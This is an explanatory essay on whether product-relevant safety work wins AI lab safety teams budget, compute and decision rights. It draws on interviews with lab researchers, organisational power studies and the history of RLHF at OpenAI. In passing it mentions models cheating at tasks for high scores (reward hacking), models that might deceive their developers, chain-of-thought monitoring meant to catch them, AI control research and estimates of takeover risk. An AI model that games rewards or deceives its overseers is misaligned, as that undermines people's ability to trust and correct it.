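# Does commercially useful safety work give safety teams influence inside AI labs?

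## The claim, who makes it, and what influence means inside a lab

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety teams, whose main job is to reduce the harm those models might do. On these teams, alignment researchers study how to get models, including future ones much more capable than today's, to do what their developers and users intend. Product safety staff deal with harms that can reach users now, such as a chatbot helping someone write a suicide note. Dangerous-capability evaluators test whether a model could, for example, help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

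Safety teams at AI labs work inside businesses under heavy commercial pressure, and researchers who worry about AI risk have long argued over how these teams can gain influence. One answer is that they should do product-relevant safety work, which also makes a model more helpful or easier to sell. Proponents argue that a team that does this work will get staff, computing power and, in time, a say over what the company trains and releases.

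The argument is a causal chain of four steps:

1. Adoption: a safety team develops a method that improves the product, and the company puts the method into use.
2. Dependence: the company comes to rely on the team, because nobody else could easily do the same work.
3. Resources: management gives the team more staff and more compute, meaning the chip time a team may use to train and run models.
4. Authority: the team gains decision rights, meaning recognised authority to change, delay or stop a training run or a release.

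A company can complete some steps in this chain without the rest. It can adopt a method and hand the upkeep to product engineers, or fund a team generously and let the chief executive overrule it whenever a launch is at stake. A method's use in a product is therefore weak evidence that its inventors gained anything, and most of what people say in favour of the argument is about adoption.

### Budget, compute and decision rights

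"Influence" here covers at least three things. The first is budget, meaning staff and money. The second is compute, which is less familiar outside the industry but matters as much as headcount for much safety research. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train several versions of the model and run each through a large set of tests, so extra staff can do little without chips.

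Chips are scarce, so managers ration them. At OpenAI, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and ranks about 300 internal research projects, according to Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Allotments are also temporary. OpenAI publicly pledged its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured. But the team drew its chips from a regular compute budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter, Fortune (2024) reported.

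Research also competes with paying customers for chips. When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company ran short of chips to serve it. In remarks that Gizmodo quoted, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described moving "a bunch of compute from research" to deployment, which he called sacrificing the future for the present. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* he added that the pain of deciding who gets compute "goes up, not down, over time". Brockman was talking about research in general at one company, so his remarks don't show whether safety teams do better or worse than other research teams. They do make the usefulness argument easier to understand, because if managers reallocate chips every few months, a team that can point to something customers noticed seems to have an advantage over a team that can't.

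A safety team can have the attention of a lab's leaders and still have no decision rights. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he described his team's role as advisory. If it recommends against a launch and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees, Pichai's decision stands. Shah thinks the demand for a veto rests on a bad model of how colleagues should work together, because it treats the safety team as the company's adversary. He may be right, but an advisory team has influence only while the chief executive is willing to listen.

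A team's freedom to choose its own projects is not one of the three kinds of influence, though outsiders can easily mistake it for one. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the safety team there has a lot of autonomy over what it studies, but that getting a technique into a production model is much harder than deciding to work on it.

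### Post-training and RLHF

Nearly everyone in this debate uses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. If you ask the model a question at this stage, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Further training, called post-training, turns this predictor into a usable assistant. Engineers usually start by training the model to imitate examples of good answers, and then often use RLHF.

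In RLHF, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88 per cent. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to produce higher-scoring answers. Engineers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise training tends to find strange answers that score highly but that no one would like.

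RLHF appeals to alignment researchers because people can recognise good behaviour without having to define it. Businesses that want a pleasant assistant value it for the same reason, which is why RLHF looks like the prime example of commercially useful safety work.

Post-training also has to reconcile requests from across the lab. Shah describes Gemini, Google's main family of models, as a single set of weights (the numbers that make up a model) that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, including speed, safety, following instructions and speaking many languages. Improving one can unexpectedly damage another. He says a new dataset is among the easier things for a safety team to get into post-training, but even that sometimes makes the model worse at something unrelated, and the team has to drop it. The people who run post-training decide many of these conflicts. At Google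 DeepMind, they include Anca Dragan, Shah's manager, who started out as head of safety and now co-leads post-training for Gemini.

### Nanda's version and Karnofsky's

Nanda put the case for usefulness bluntly in his 2025 interview: "If your safety work doesn't advance capabilities, it's probably bad safety work." He argued that the goal of safety is a model that does what people want, and people pay for that. Companies already lose business when models invent facts, when users talk models out of their rules, and when models cheat at a task to get a high score (reward hacking). He was therefore suspicious of work with no path to making a system behave better. He made an exception for evaluations, which help in another way, and he accepted research that doesn't help today's models as long as it becomes relevant eventually. He judges a project by whether it advances safety more than it advances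 general capabilities.

The interviewer objected that if a piece of safety work makes the product better, the company will do it with or without a safety team. Nanda replied that companies are not efficient markets on the inside. Nobody has the job of looking across the whole firm for missed opportunities, most people are busy, and machine learning culture favours problems that are visible today. When a problem becomes urgent, staff choose a quick fix, usually more training data. He expects that to work for many faults but to fail for deception, where he wants better tools ready in advance.

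This answers the question of adoption well, but it is less reassuring about whether the company will depend on the safety team. A company that would never have noticed the opportunity by itself may not recognize how much the team contributed by finding it.

Nanda's more interesting point is that adopting one safety technique makes later ones easier to add. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A product group might want this simply to catch reward hacking. Once it exists, the safety team has working code, a precedent, data on the overhead, and allies who will push for the technique for their own reasons. A later request for something that matters mainly for dangerous future models is then small, because it becomes "Add this additional thing to the thing we're already doing" rather than a request for a whole new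 component. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reflects a similar preference for work that can be tested in the near term. It describes his team's turn from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods it can check on current ones.

In this story, though, support builds for the technique. The allies want the monitor and might be just as happy if another group maintained it. Nanda did not claim that the safety team would also gain staff, chips or a veto. Asked how insiders steer a company's larger decisions, he described a different mechanism, in which a few people become trusted technical advisers. They earn that trust by being accurate, which includes saying when a concern is scaremongering, so that executives listen when something really is worrying. He credited much of Shah's influence at DeepMind to this approach and said that most safety staff contribute by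 giving those few senior people evidence and finished code. Good technical work helps with both mechanisms, but an adviser could also win trust through correct warnings that never improved a product.

Holden Karnofsky makes a related argument about a different benefit, which is that rival labs may copy safety work once it becomes cheap enough. He advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he pointed out that he is married to the company's president and is "not exactly a neutral party". He argued that a lab at the frontier can do the expensive early research needed to lower the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance involved in making a model aligned. Rivals would then have little reason not to copy the result. He compared this with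 solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete on price.

His examples are RLHF, constitutional AI (in which a model learns from feedback that follows a written list of principles) and character training, all of which have spread through the industry. He acknowledged the complaint that their popularity only shows they were commercial improvements all along, but declined to settle it.

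Karnofsky's argument is about influence between companies, and it counts against the idea that a team gains power inside its own. In his account, safety work succeeds when competitors adopt a method. But once every competitor uses a method, a company can get it from many people. The team that invented it becomes easier to replace, or more substitutable in economists' terms, so its standing inside the company should fall even if its work has greatly benefited the world.

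The one link he did offer between safety and resources was recruitment. He said many of the best people at Anthropic joined because they want the company to pay the safety tax. Their talent gives the company slack, which lets it do more safety work. This link doesn't depend on safety methods improving the product. He also granted that fiercer competition might use up the slack, calling it "a very strong possibility".

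### Christiano's different reasons for RLHF

Paul Christiano did more than almost anyone to turn RLHF from an idea into a working method, and he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. In 2023 he published a defence of that work against critics in the safety community who thought it had done net harm, but he relied mostly on reasons other than the usefulness argument.

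Before 2017, he recalled, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on costly human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the deeper problems such training might have. Showing that it worked removed that objection. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges, share RLHF's main component, a reward learned from an expensive overseer. Researchers also learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating. People who turn an idea into a working system also gain practical skill that a field would lack if it avoided all useful work on principle.

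The closest he came to an argument about influence was writing that it is hard to interest people in the failures of RLHF when nobody has built it or seen it fail. He meant researchers and other sceptical audiences. He did not argue that the work would get his team more chips or more say with OpenAI's management.

One part of Christiano's defence is in tension with the usefulness argument. To answer the charge that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI, he argued that it had made little commercial difference, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could do a lot. If he was right, OpenAI could have got most of the commercial benefit without the team and had little reason to give it authority in return. So one can accept his technical reasons and still expect a team like his to gain no power from the work. Critics replied that RLHF was the main thing separating ChatGPT from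 earlier models. If they were right, the team had much more bargaining power.

### The rival view: leaders fund what they believe in

Perhaps what safety teams get depends on the convictions of a lab's leaders and has little to do with the teams' usefulness. Shah gave the clearest evidence for this from inside a lab. He said that concern about safety was one of the reasons Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind, and that the company had an AGI safety team well before Shah arrived. He also said it was spending money on the team that it "didn't really need to spend". If so, DeepMind funded the team before there was any product for it to improve. Shah was speaking for himself, benefited from the arrangement, and gave no figures, but he is a reasonable witness to the order of events.

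Some critics of the labs draw a harsher conclusion from the same premise. They argue that if leaders only pretend to care about alignment, the safety team won't get the compute, hires or cooperation it needs, whatever it produces, and management will get in the way once its findings threaten profits. Doing useful work would bring such a team more of that work to do, but not more influence.

Shah's own account mixes conviction and usefulness. He advises outsiders to think of companies as apathetic, because they do care but can manage only a few safety changes at a time. He therefore suggests that anyone with a proposal set out exactly what to do and show that it won't conflict with the company's other constraints. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, described the change on Shah's team as a shift from working out the ideal approach to getting the obvious useful thing adopted inside a complicated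 organisation. On this reading, conviction explains why the team exists and roughly how big it is, while its ideas are adopted when they place little burden on the company and fit the product well. The usefulness argument would then explain which safety ideas a lab adopts, but not the resources it gives the team.

Written rules can also create demand for safety work. Nanda described how Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an early warning for offensive hacking ability under DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that ties tested capabilities to safeguards. The warning created energy and interest in building defences before they were strictly needed. He calls such moments "managed crises". A safety team can gain a lot from one without having improved the product beforehand.

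The two views are hard to separate where leaders are both convinced that safety matters and commercially successful. Anthropic's founders, for example, say safety is the point of the company, and its products also use methods that its safety researchers developed. Either fact could explain a well-resourced safety team. The cases that can separate the views are those where leaders' conviction and commercial usefulness don't occur together, such as a new chief executive with different beliefs, a safety team that does valuable research with no product use, or a useful team that loses the leader who supported it.

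### What would count as evidence

Adoption is the easiest step to check. A technical report, or several staff members independently, would have to confirm that a released model uses the method and that the safety team originated it. Even then, if product engineers were already building the same thing, the safety team's version is weak evidence of what safety teams can achieve.

The test of whether a lab depends on its safety team is what would happen if the team left. A company that struggles to maintain its models after a group of safety researchers resigns, or that pays heavily to keep them, depends on those people. If product engineers take over the method and nothing visibly breaks, the company depended on the method but not on the researchers who developed it. Praise from executives is poor evidence either way, because they can praise a team whether or not the company depends on it.

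For the resources step to hold, the safety team's staff or compute would have to grow after the lab adopts its work, and faster than the lab as a whole, since almost every team at a fast-growing company gets bigger. The team also has to be able to use the increase on questions it chose itself. Chips that run the post-training pipeline for the next release are resources for the product, even if safety staff submit the jobs. Outsiders rarely see these numbers, and most accounts come from company announcements or from former staff with grievances, so a public promise with a figure, such as OpenAI's 20 per cent, is unusually useful as a test.

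Authority needs the strictest standard. Strong evidence would be a case where the safety team objected, someone with a commercial stake wanted to go ahead, and the release changed or slipped. A written rule that names the team and lets it stop a launch would also count, if the company adopted it because of the team's value to the product and not because of a law or a founder's beliefs. Dragan's move from head of safety to co-lead of Gemini post-training is hard to judge by this standard. It gave someone from the safety side real power, and Shah says his objections to a launch now go up through Dragan. But the power comes with the post-training job, so a successor with no interest in safety would have it too.

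## Why usefulness might bring power: bargaining models and evidence from other organisations

Sociologists have been asking since the 1960s why some departments win more money and authority than others. Michel Crozier's study of the French tobacco monopoly became a standard example. According to O'Byrne's thesis on power between departments, the maintenance engineers at a tobacco plant had far more power than their formal position gave them. The plant's only serious uncertainty was whether the machines would keep running, and only the engineers had the technical knowledge to maintain them. People who argue that useful safety work brings influence are, in effect, hoping that a safety team can get into the same position.

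### The 1971 theory

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues set out to turn Crozier's observation into a theory and test it. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), they argued that departments get power from the division of labour. Every department needs things that other departments control, and the one that controls what the others need most has power over them. Its power depends on how well it copes with uncertainty, how central it is and how hard it is to replace.

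A company can't be sure of its supplies, production or sales, and a department that copes with one of these uncertainties makes everyone else's work more predictable. It can prevent a problem, forecast it so that others can plan, or absorb it when it arrives. In an AI lab, alignment researchers prevent a problem when they train a model not to flatter its users. Evaluators forecast one when they find before a launch that a model can help someone break into a network, and product safety staff absorb one when they handle abuse after the launch.

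Hickson's team divided centrality into pervasiveness, which is the number of other departments that deal with a given department, and immediacy, which is how quickly the company's main work would suffer if that department stopped. O'Byrne's example is a finance department, which deals with everybody through the budget but could stop budgeting for a while without halting production. If a purchasing office stopped work, the production line would stop once the stock ran out, even though the office may deal with few people.

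By this measure, alignment researchers who study models that don't exist yet have almost no immediacy, since few people outside the team would notice for months if they stopped working. The people who run post-training have a great deal. If company policy says that no model ships without dangerous-capability tests, a strike by the evaluators who run them would hold up the next release, but management could remove that immediacy by rewriting the policy.

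Substitutability is how easily the company could get the same work done by someone else. Hickson's team thought routine made people easier to replace, because once a job becomes a procedure, others can follow it. In the tobacco plant, a schedule of preventive maintenance would have taken away much of the engineers' control.

This is awkward for safety researchers, because good safety practice tends to make their work routine. The tobacco engineers had an incentive to keep their methods to themselves, but a safety team that wants every lab to use its method will publish it, document it and automate whatever it can. If the theory is right, each of those steps makes the team easier to replace.

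Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argued that a department's power comes from its place in the flow of work through the whole organisation, not from the balance of dependence between it and each other department, and their findings supported this. On that view, a safety team gains little power by helping the product group with one problem after another, and would gain more by running a stage that every release has to pass through. But the power would then belong to whoever runs that stage, and the same difficulty makes Anca Dragan's move into Gemini post-training hard to interpret.

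### Breweries and universities

To test the theory, Hickson's team chose small breweries, and then packaging factories, because each had the same easily understood set of departments, which the team could compare directly. Hickson wrote in a short 1989 memoir, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, that the project took 22 months of working time, used several methods of collecting data and gave clear results. Hinings, Hickson and their co-authors published the test in 1974.

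They found support for every part of the theory and ranked the parts. Coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, being hard to replace, and pervasiveness. So a particular kind of usefulness did go with power in these companies, which supports the usefulness argument. The low rank of replaceability is harder to apply to AI labs. In a small brewery, nobody outside the engineering department is likely to take over the engineers' work, whereas many people in a lab could learn to run a safety team's training method.

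The other early test was in a setting closer to a research lab. In *The Bases and Use of Power in Organizational Decision Making* (1974), Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer studied 29 departments of the University of Illinois. They asked each department head to rate the power of every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale, and checked the ratings against membership of important university committees. They expected departments to gain power by bringing in resources that the university badly needed.

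A department's rated power correlated most strongly with the proportion of its faculty paid from outside grants and contracts, at 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.66 for national rank, 0.62 for the number of graduate students, and only 0.14 for undergraduate teaching.

That last figure is surprising given the department heads' stated opinions. When the researchers asked which contributions mattered most to the university, the heads ranked the number of undergraduates third of seven and outside grants fourth. Everybody agreed that teaching undergraduates was valuable, but it brought hardly any power.

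One plausible reason is that each grant is credited to a particular department. If the physicists leave, the university loses their grants. Undergraduates enrol at the university as a whole, so their value is hard to credit to any one department. A safety team's contribution to a chatbot is more like teaching, because customers subscribe to the whole product and it is hard to tell how much of the subscription income comes from the model's better behaviour.

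In a companion paper on the same university, Pfeffer and Salancik found that a department's power predicted its share of the budget, even after they allowed for its workload, national rank and faculty size. The budgets of the more powerful departments also followed teaching load and student demand less closely. So power may bring money as well as result from it, and a correlation at one university can't show which came first. A department with money can hire well-known professors, who win grants, which give the department more say over the budget.

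Salancik and Pfeffer also found that departments used their power most to get university fellowships for graduate students, which department heads rated as both the scarcest and the most critical resource. Power was unrelated to who got faculty summer fellowships, which were less scarce. At an AI lab the scarce and critical resource is chips, so if the pattern carries over, a team's power should be most visible in how much compute it gets.

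Later work on universities gives a more mixed picture. Hills and Mahoney (1978) compared years of plenty and years of shortage across 30 units of the University of Minnesota. In good years, discretionary money mostly followed a unit's previous budget and its workload. In lean years, the best predictor was whether the unit had an advisory board of outsiders, so outside supporters seem to have protected a unit better than a heavy workload did. The measure closest to grant income was the matching money that the university added to a unit's grants. Units with more of it got smaller increases in the lean years, but it is a poor measure of what a unit brings in.

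Chaffee found in 1981 that power still affected budgets at Stanford, where the provost's office allocated money against explicit criteria, but less than it did in Illinois. AI labs may also differ in how much power affects the allocation of resources. OpenAI's practice of ranking some 300 research projects sounds closer to Stanford's system than to a contest between departments, but much depends on who does the ranking and by what criteria.

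### Does a department that becomes more useful become more powerful?

According to the usefulness argument, a safety team that starts doing valuable work will then gain staff, chips and authority. Most tests of the theory measured departments at a single point in time, so they can show a correlation between power and being hard to replace, but not that becoming hard to replace makes a department powerful.

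Lachman tried to close this gap in 1989 by measuring the same organisations twice within two years. Both times, departments that scored well on the theory's conditions had more power, as it predicted. But once Lachman allowed for a department's initial power, changes in the conditions had no relation to its power at the end. The best predictor of a department's power was its earlier power. Lachman suspected that coping with uncertainty and being irreplaceable might be signs of power rather than sources of it. O'Byrne points out that, if so, finding these traits in powerful departments does not explain how they became powerful.

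This is the most damaging result for the usefulness argument in the older literature, but it rests largely on one study. O'Byrne knew of no other study that had followed departments over time, and suggests that two years may have been too short because an organisation's shared sense of which work matters changes slowly. Labs reorganise quickly, so their power structures might adjust faster.

Crawford (1997), in *Information As a Strategic Contingency*, covered a longer period, comparing American liberal arts college libraries in 1981–82 and 1989–90. Libraries were buying computers during this period. Crawford sent questionnaires to 487 library directors and got usable replies from 416. The study measured a library's power by its share of the college budget, its staff size and the director's own sense of how its power had changed.

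Crawford used a method that looks for weighted combinations of causes that move together with combinations of outcomes. Substitutability, measured by whether other offices could do the library's work and how hard it was to hire qualified librarians, had weights close to zero almost everywhere. Of the links the theory predicts, the strongest was between how central directors thought their library had become and how powerful they thought it had become. Each director answered both questions in the same questionnaire, so the link may reflect little more than how they felt about the job.

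Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, found partial support for a modified version of the theory among 54 administrators at five universities. In that version, the link between the theory's conditions and a department's power depends on whether the department controls something others need. A safety team could handle a problem well without controlling the solution.

Departments that already have power can also change the rules. O'Byrne relays a story about the university that Pfeffer and Salancik studied. Its most powerful department favoured allocating money by student numbers until a sharp shift in enrolment began to move power towards weaker departments. A new directive then cut the link between budgets and enrolment. A product group might similarly get the rules for allocating chips changed if a safety team's usefulness threatened its share.

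Cathy Enz's 1986 research fits better with the idea that leaders fund what they believe in. Enz found that departments whose values were closest to those of senior management had more power, and argued that power goes to the departments that get to define which uncertainties matter. In labs, this connects the two explanations. Alignment researchers can help with the uncertainty about whether a model might one day deceive its developers, but they gain from helping only if leaders think the uncertainty is real, because otherwise leaders won't feel dependent on them.

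### An illustrative calculation

The gap between being valuable and having leverage is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are invented.

Suppose an alignment team's training method is worth 10 units a year to its company, and at first only the team understands it. If the team stopped work, keeping the method running for the year would cost the company 8 units in new hiring, delays and expensive mistakes. The company would accept that cost because the method is worth more, so it would lose at most 8 units if the team stopped. Management should therefore be willing to grant any set of requests that costs less than 8 units.

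Suppose the team wants extra tests before each release, which would lower the company's payoff by 0.5 units, a guaranteed share of chips, which would lower it by 3, and the right to delay a launch by a month, which would lower it by 4. The company is better off agreeing to all three, for a total loss of 7.5, than losing the team.

A year later the team has published the method and product engineers have learnt to run it. The method is still worth 10 units, but replacing the team would cost only 1. Since the company now loses only 1 if the team stops, it will grant the extra tests but refuse the chips and the right to delay.

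In general, the ceiling on the team's leverage is the smaller of V, the value of the work, and C, the cost of getting it from someone else. If the team now doubles the value of its method to 20 units, the ceiling stays at 1. Becoming more useful raises leverage only while V is smaller than C, that is, when a team has rare skills that the company doesn't yet get much out of. Neel Nanda's advice to do work that improves models may well bring power to such a team, but a team whose method is already standard practice gains none from more usefulness of the same kind.

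The calculation counts only the method the team has already handed over, but the company may also want the next one. If it expects another method worth 5 units a year that nobody else is likely to find, the team's ceiling rises from 1 to 6. A team can therefore keep its leverage by continuing to invent, if management believes it will. Management may be hard to convince when the research is on problems that haven't appeared yet.

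The ceiling also assumes that the team would really stop working. Safety researchers tend to think their work reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so refusing to do it would defeat their purpose, and managers know this. The threat is usually to resign, which each researcher can do only once.

### Shlegeris's model of safety and usefulness

Redwood Research works on ways to limit the damage AI systems could do even if they were trying to cause harm. Buck Shlegeris, who works there, uses a model in which this kind of bargaining is one case among several. In Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a developer chooses between the safety and the usefulness of an AI system, and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. That sacrifice can be measured in speed, so a safety measure might be equivalent to slowing all of the developer's work by 20 per cent.

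Someone who wants more safety can improve the technology, so that the same sacrifice of usefulness produces more safety. Or they can enlarge the safety budget, the amount of usefulness the developer is willing to give up. A larger budget allows for safety measures that sacrifice little usefulness, and at the other extreme the developer might hold back a model whose risks it can't control.

Product-relevant safety work belongs on the technology side of this model, and it is the most attractive kind because it requires zero or negative sacrifice. A method that makes an AI model both safer and easier to sell needs no safety budget, so adopting it does not show how much a lab would give up for safety when safety and sales conflict. Decision rights matter in those conflicts, because a veto is unnecessary when everyone wants the change.

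How a developer sets its budget depends on its motives. Shlegeris describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but feels forced to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. It spends its small budget on the measures that reduce the most risk for their cost, so a safety team there needs good methods and accurate estimates rather than leverage.

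The model also gives some support to the usefulness argument. If extra capability is worth less to a developer the more it already has, then anything that makes a reasonable developer stronger will lead it to spend more on safety. A safety team whose work improves the product would therefore indirectly increase the safety budget. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it looks, because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. Management also controls the budget, so it could spend the increase on outside contractors instead of the team.

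Under "limited political will", the company cares less about the risks than the safety advocate does, but the advocate has some influence over it. The simplest case is a negotiation between the company and staff who could quit. The company agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the staff choose the changes that improve safety most within that limit. In the calculation above, the total can't exceed the smaller of V and C.

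Staff don't have to work on safety to bargain in this way. Shlegeris suggests getting more of a company's valuable employees to press for better safety choices, and a product engineer the company can't do without could press as hard as any alignment researcher. If so, an ambitious person who wanted leverage might do better to become indispensable in post-training or chip engineering than to look for safety research with commercial uses.

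Shlegeris also describes a way to enlarge the budget without bargaining. If a company shares the advocate's values but thinks the danger is small, evidence that the danger is real will change what it wants to do, and it will be grateful for the information. This is close to Nanda's account of the trusted technical adviser. The team benefits from being right about risk, even if its finding doesn't improve any product.

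### Where the model fails

A developer often acts on safety to satisfy somebody else, who may have different ideas about what is dangerous. Shlegeris argues that if the pressure comes from employees who haven't thought much about safety, the company will adopt whatever calms them most easily. Outside risk assessors have to make arguments that their own audience will accept, so the company will work on the things the assessors can justify. Lawmakers have to choose countermeasures in advance, favour ones that inspectors can check, and contend with company lobbyists.

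In those conditions a technique can add a lot of safety for the burden it places on the company and still go unused. Shlegeris recommends asking how politically feasible a request is, which depends on that burden and also on whether outsiders can understand the request, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone can verify that the company has done it. One reason he has favoured AI control, the kind of research that Redwood does, is that outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than they can evaluate whether a model is aligned.

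Shlegeris is doubtful about a law limiting the risk of AI takeover that each company may impose per year. It would make companies choose safety measures efficiently, but he expects the real risk to be so high, roughly 10 or 20 per cent a year, that a government which believed the figure would do something much more drastic. If a law did set a limit, he would expect companies' risk assessments to be wrong.

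A safety team's commercial value can therefore differ from its political value. A team may gain staff by running easily understood tests that a regulator or board likes to see, even if its work doesn't improve the product. A team with a cheap and effective training method may gain nothing if the people putting pressure on the company have never heard of the problem it solves.

### Ten people on the inside

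Shlegeris had earlier imagined a company where the safety staff, ten people seriously worried about catastrophic risk from AI systems that don't do what their developers intend, have almost no bargaining power. The company pays lip service to AI risk in general but doesn't take this risk seriously. Like many start-ups, it lets people do things if they simply get on with them. The ten keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

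Shlegeris imagines safety staff having perhaps 3 per cent of the company's compute, so their measures have to use little of it. The measures also can't make other teams' work harder, because the company would reverse them. He concluded that researchers should look for techniques whose complexity stays inside one team.

The ten have influence because they cause the company no trouble, which is almost the reverse of the usefulness argument. They don't need the company to depend on them, but they can get only concessions too small for it to notice, and they certainly can't delay a release.

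Rohin Shah thought even this was optimistic. He objected that almost nothing useful leaves everyone else's workflow unchanged, because production systems are complicated and the companies that build them work under many constraints. He allowed one possible exception, after-the-fact checks on records of how the company uses its own models.

Shah based his estimate of the group's compute partly on how useful its work would be to the company. Ten people among a thousand researchers might start with 1 per cent. He would cut that because safety teams need fewer chips than teams building more capable models, and because the group's work must be less useful to the company than what the other researchers are doing, or the others would already be doing it. He arrived at about 0.3 per cent, which he thought was enough for some useful safety work. The 1 per cent figure relied on the ten asking for things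 that look reasonable from several points of view, such as monitoring the company's internal use of AI.

That last step assumes that the company notices its best opportunities, which Nanda disputes. Both of them work on the same side of Google DeepMind, so they disagree despite having similar evidence. Even if Nanda is right, a team has to prove that its neglected project is worth more than the work it would displace, and it starts with few chips to do so.

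Shlegeris is now less enthusiastic about the plan. He still thinks it fairly likely that a few people using techniques that demand little of the company will prevent a good deal of harm, but he puts relatively more weight than before on getting companies to accept larger sacrifices. He also worries that taking the company's point of view for so long trained him to think about what people can do with weak influence rather than how to cause major changes.

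### Ethics staff in technology companies

Before the current AI labs grew large, academics interviewed some of the people technology companies employed to deal with the ethics of their AI products. These staff mostly worked on harms such as unfair treatment of particular groups rather than on alignment, but their position was similar because they had to persuade product teams to spend time on something the teams hadn't asked for.

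*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners about what helped and hindered responsible AI work. Companies commonly acted in response to pressure from outsiders such as journalists or regulators. Fairness was often in nobody's job description, and discussions of it tended to become poorly informed arguments about how much performance the company would lose. In Hickson's terms, the uncertainty that ethics staff coped with was bad publicity, so we would expect their standing to rise with a scandal and fall when the press lost interest.

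For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues spoke to 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies' official policies had little connection with what happened in practice. Work revolved around product launches, and raising an ethical problem near a launch meant asking people to miss a deadline. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

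The trouble with metrics supports only a weak version of the usefulness argument, that a team without countable results is at a disadvantage. Neither study compared ethics staff who argued in terms of product metrics with staff who didn't, so they don't show whether the first group won more money or authority. The reorganisations are also a problem for any plan that depends on building up credit slowly, because a safety team can spend a year becoming valuable to a product group that is then split in two.

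*It's about Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports ethical concerns from software engineers in general, not only people in ethics jobs, based on 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because of their own insecure position or what their organisations rewarded. Most of these people did work that their employers wanted and paid for, so this is evidence against the idea that doing valuable work is enough to give people influence. The paper's proposed remedy is collective power, which makes sense if the obstacle is replaceability, because a company can replace one engineer fairly cheaply but a hundred only at great expense.

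Interviews like these depend on what people remember and choose to tell, and they over-represent people with complaints. The industry they describe has also changed. In 2021 a company could usually treat algorithmic unfairness as a reputational issue. By 2025, Nanda could point to customers leaving because models made up facts or cheated at tasks, so some safety teams now have the measurable results that the ethics staff lacked. But product engineers have their own reasons to fix the faults that customers notice, and they don't need a safety team's permission to try.

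## How an alignment method enters a product, and who owns it afterwards

Labs often publish papers about the methods they put into their products. There is enough of a record to trace both RLHF at OpenAI and activation probes at Google DeepMind from a safety team into a model that customers use, but it is harder to trace what happened to the teams afterwards.

### RLHF at OpenAI, 2017 to 2022

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing RLHF with a program in place of the human judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. For the first paper, published that year, Christiano and his co-authors used people's judgements to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games.

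Christiano wanted to try language models next. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined the company around then, convinced that language models were the most important place to study RLHF, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it. Christiano had hoped to have a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team finished its first project in 2019, after building a lot of infrastructure while other researchers at the company were still developing GPT-2.

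The results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) were not commercially impressive. People preferred summaries from the team's models to those from models trained only by imitation, and even to summaries written by humans, but not to those from a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text.

Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers collected a large set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. This time people preferred the models' summaries to those written by humans and to those from much larger models trained only by imitation. The models also summarised news articles nearly as well as people had, without any training on news. Christiano thought the method now looked ready for a product.

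Some of the team started putting the method into a product. Ryan Lowe, an author of the summarisation paper, ended up leading that effort, which became a separate team. Others turned to tasks in which people need an AI system's help with part of the work. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over. In January 2022 OpenAI made the resulting models, called InstructGPT, the default on its API, the service through which developers pay to use its models. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), presented this as the first use of its alignment research in a product.

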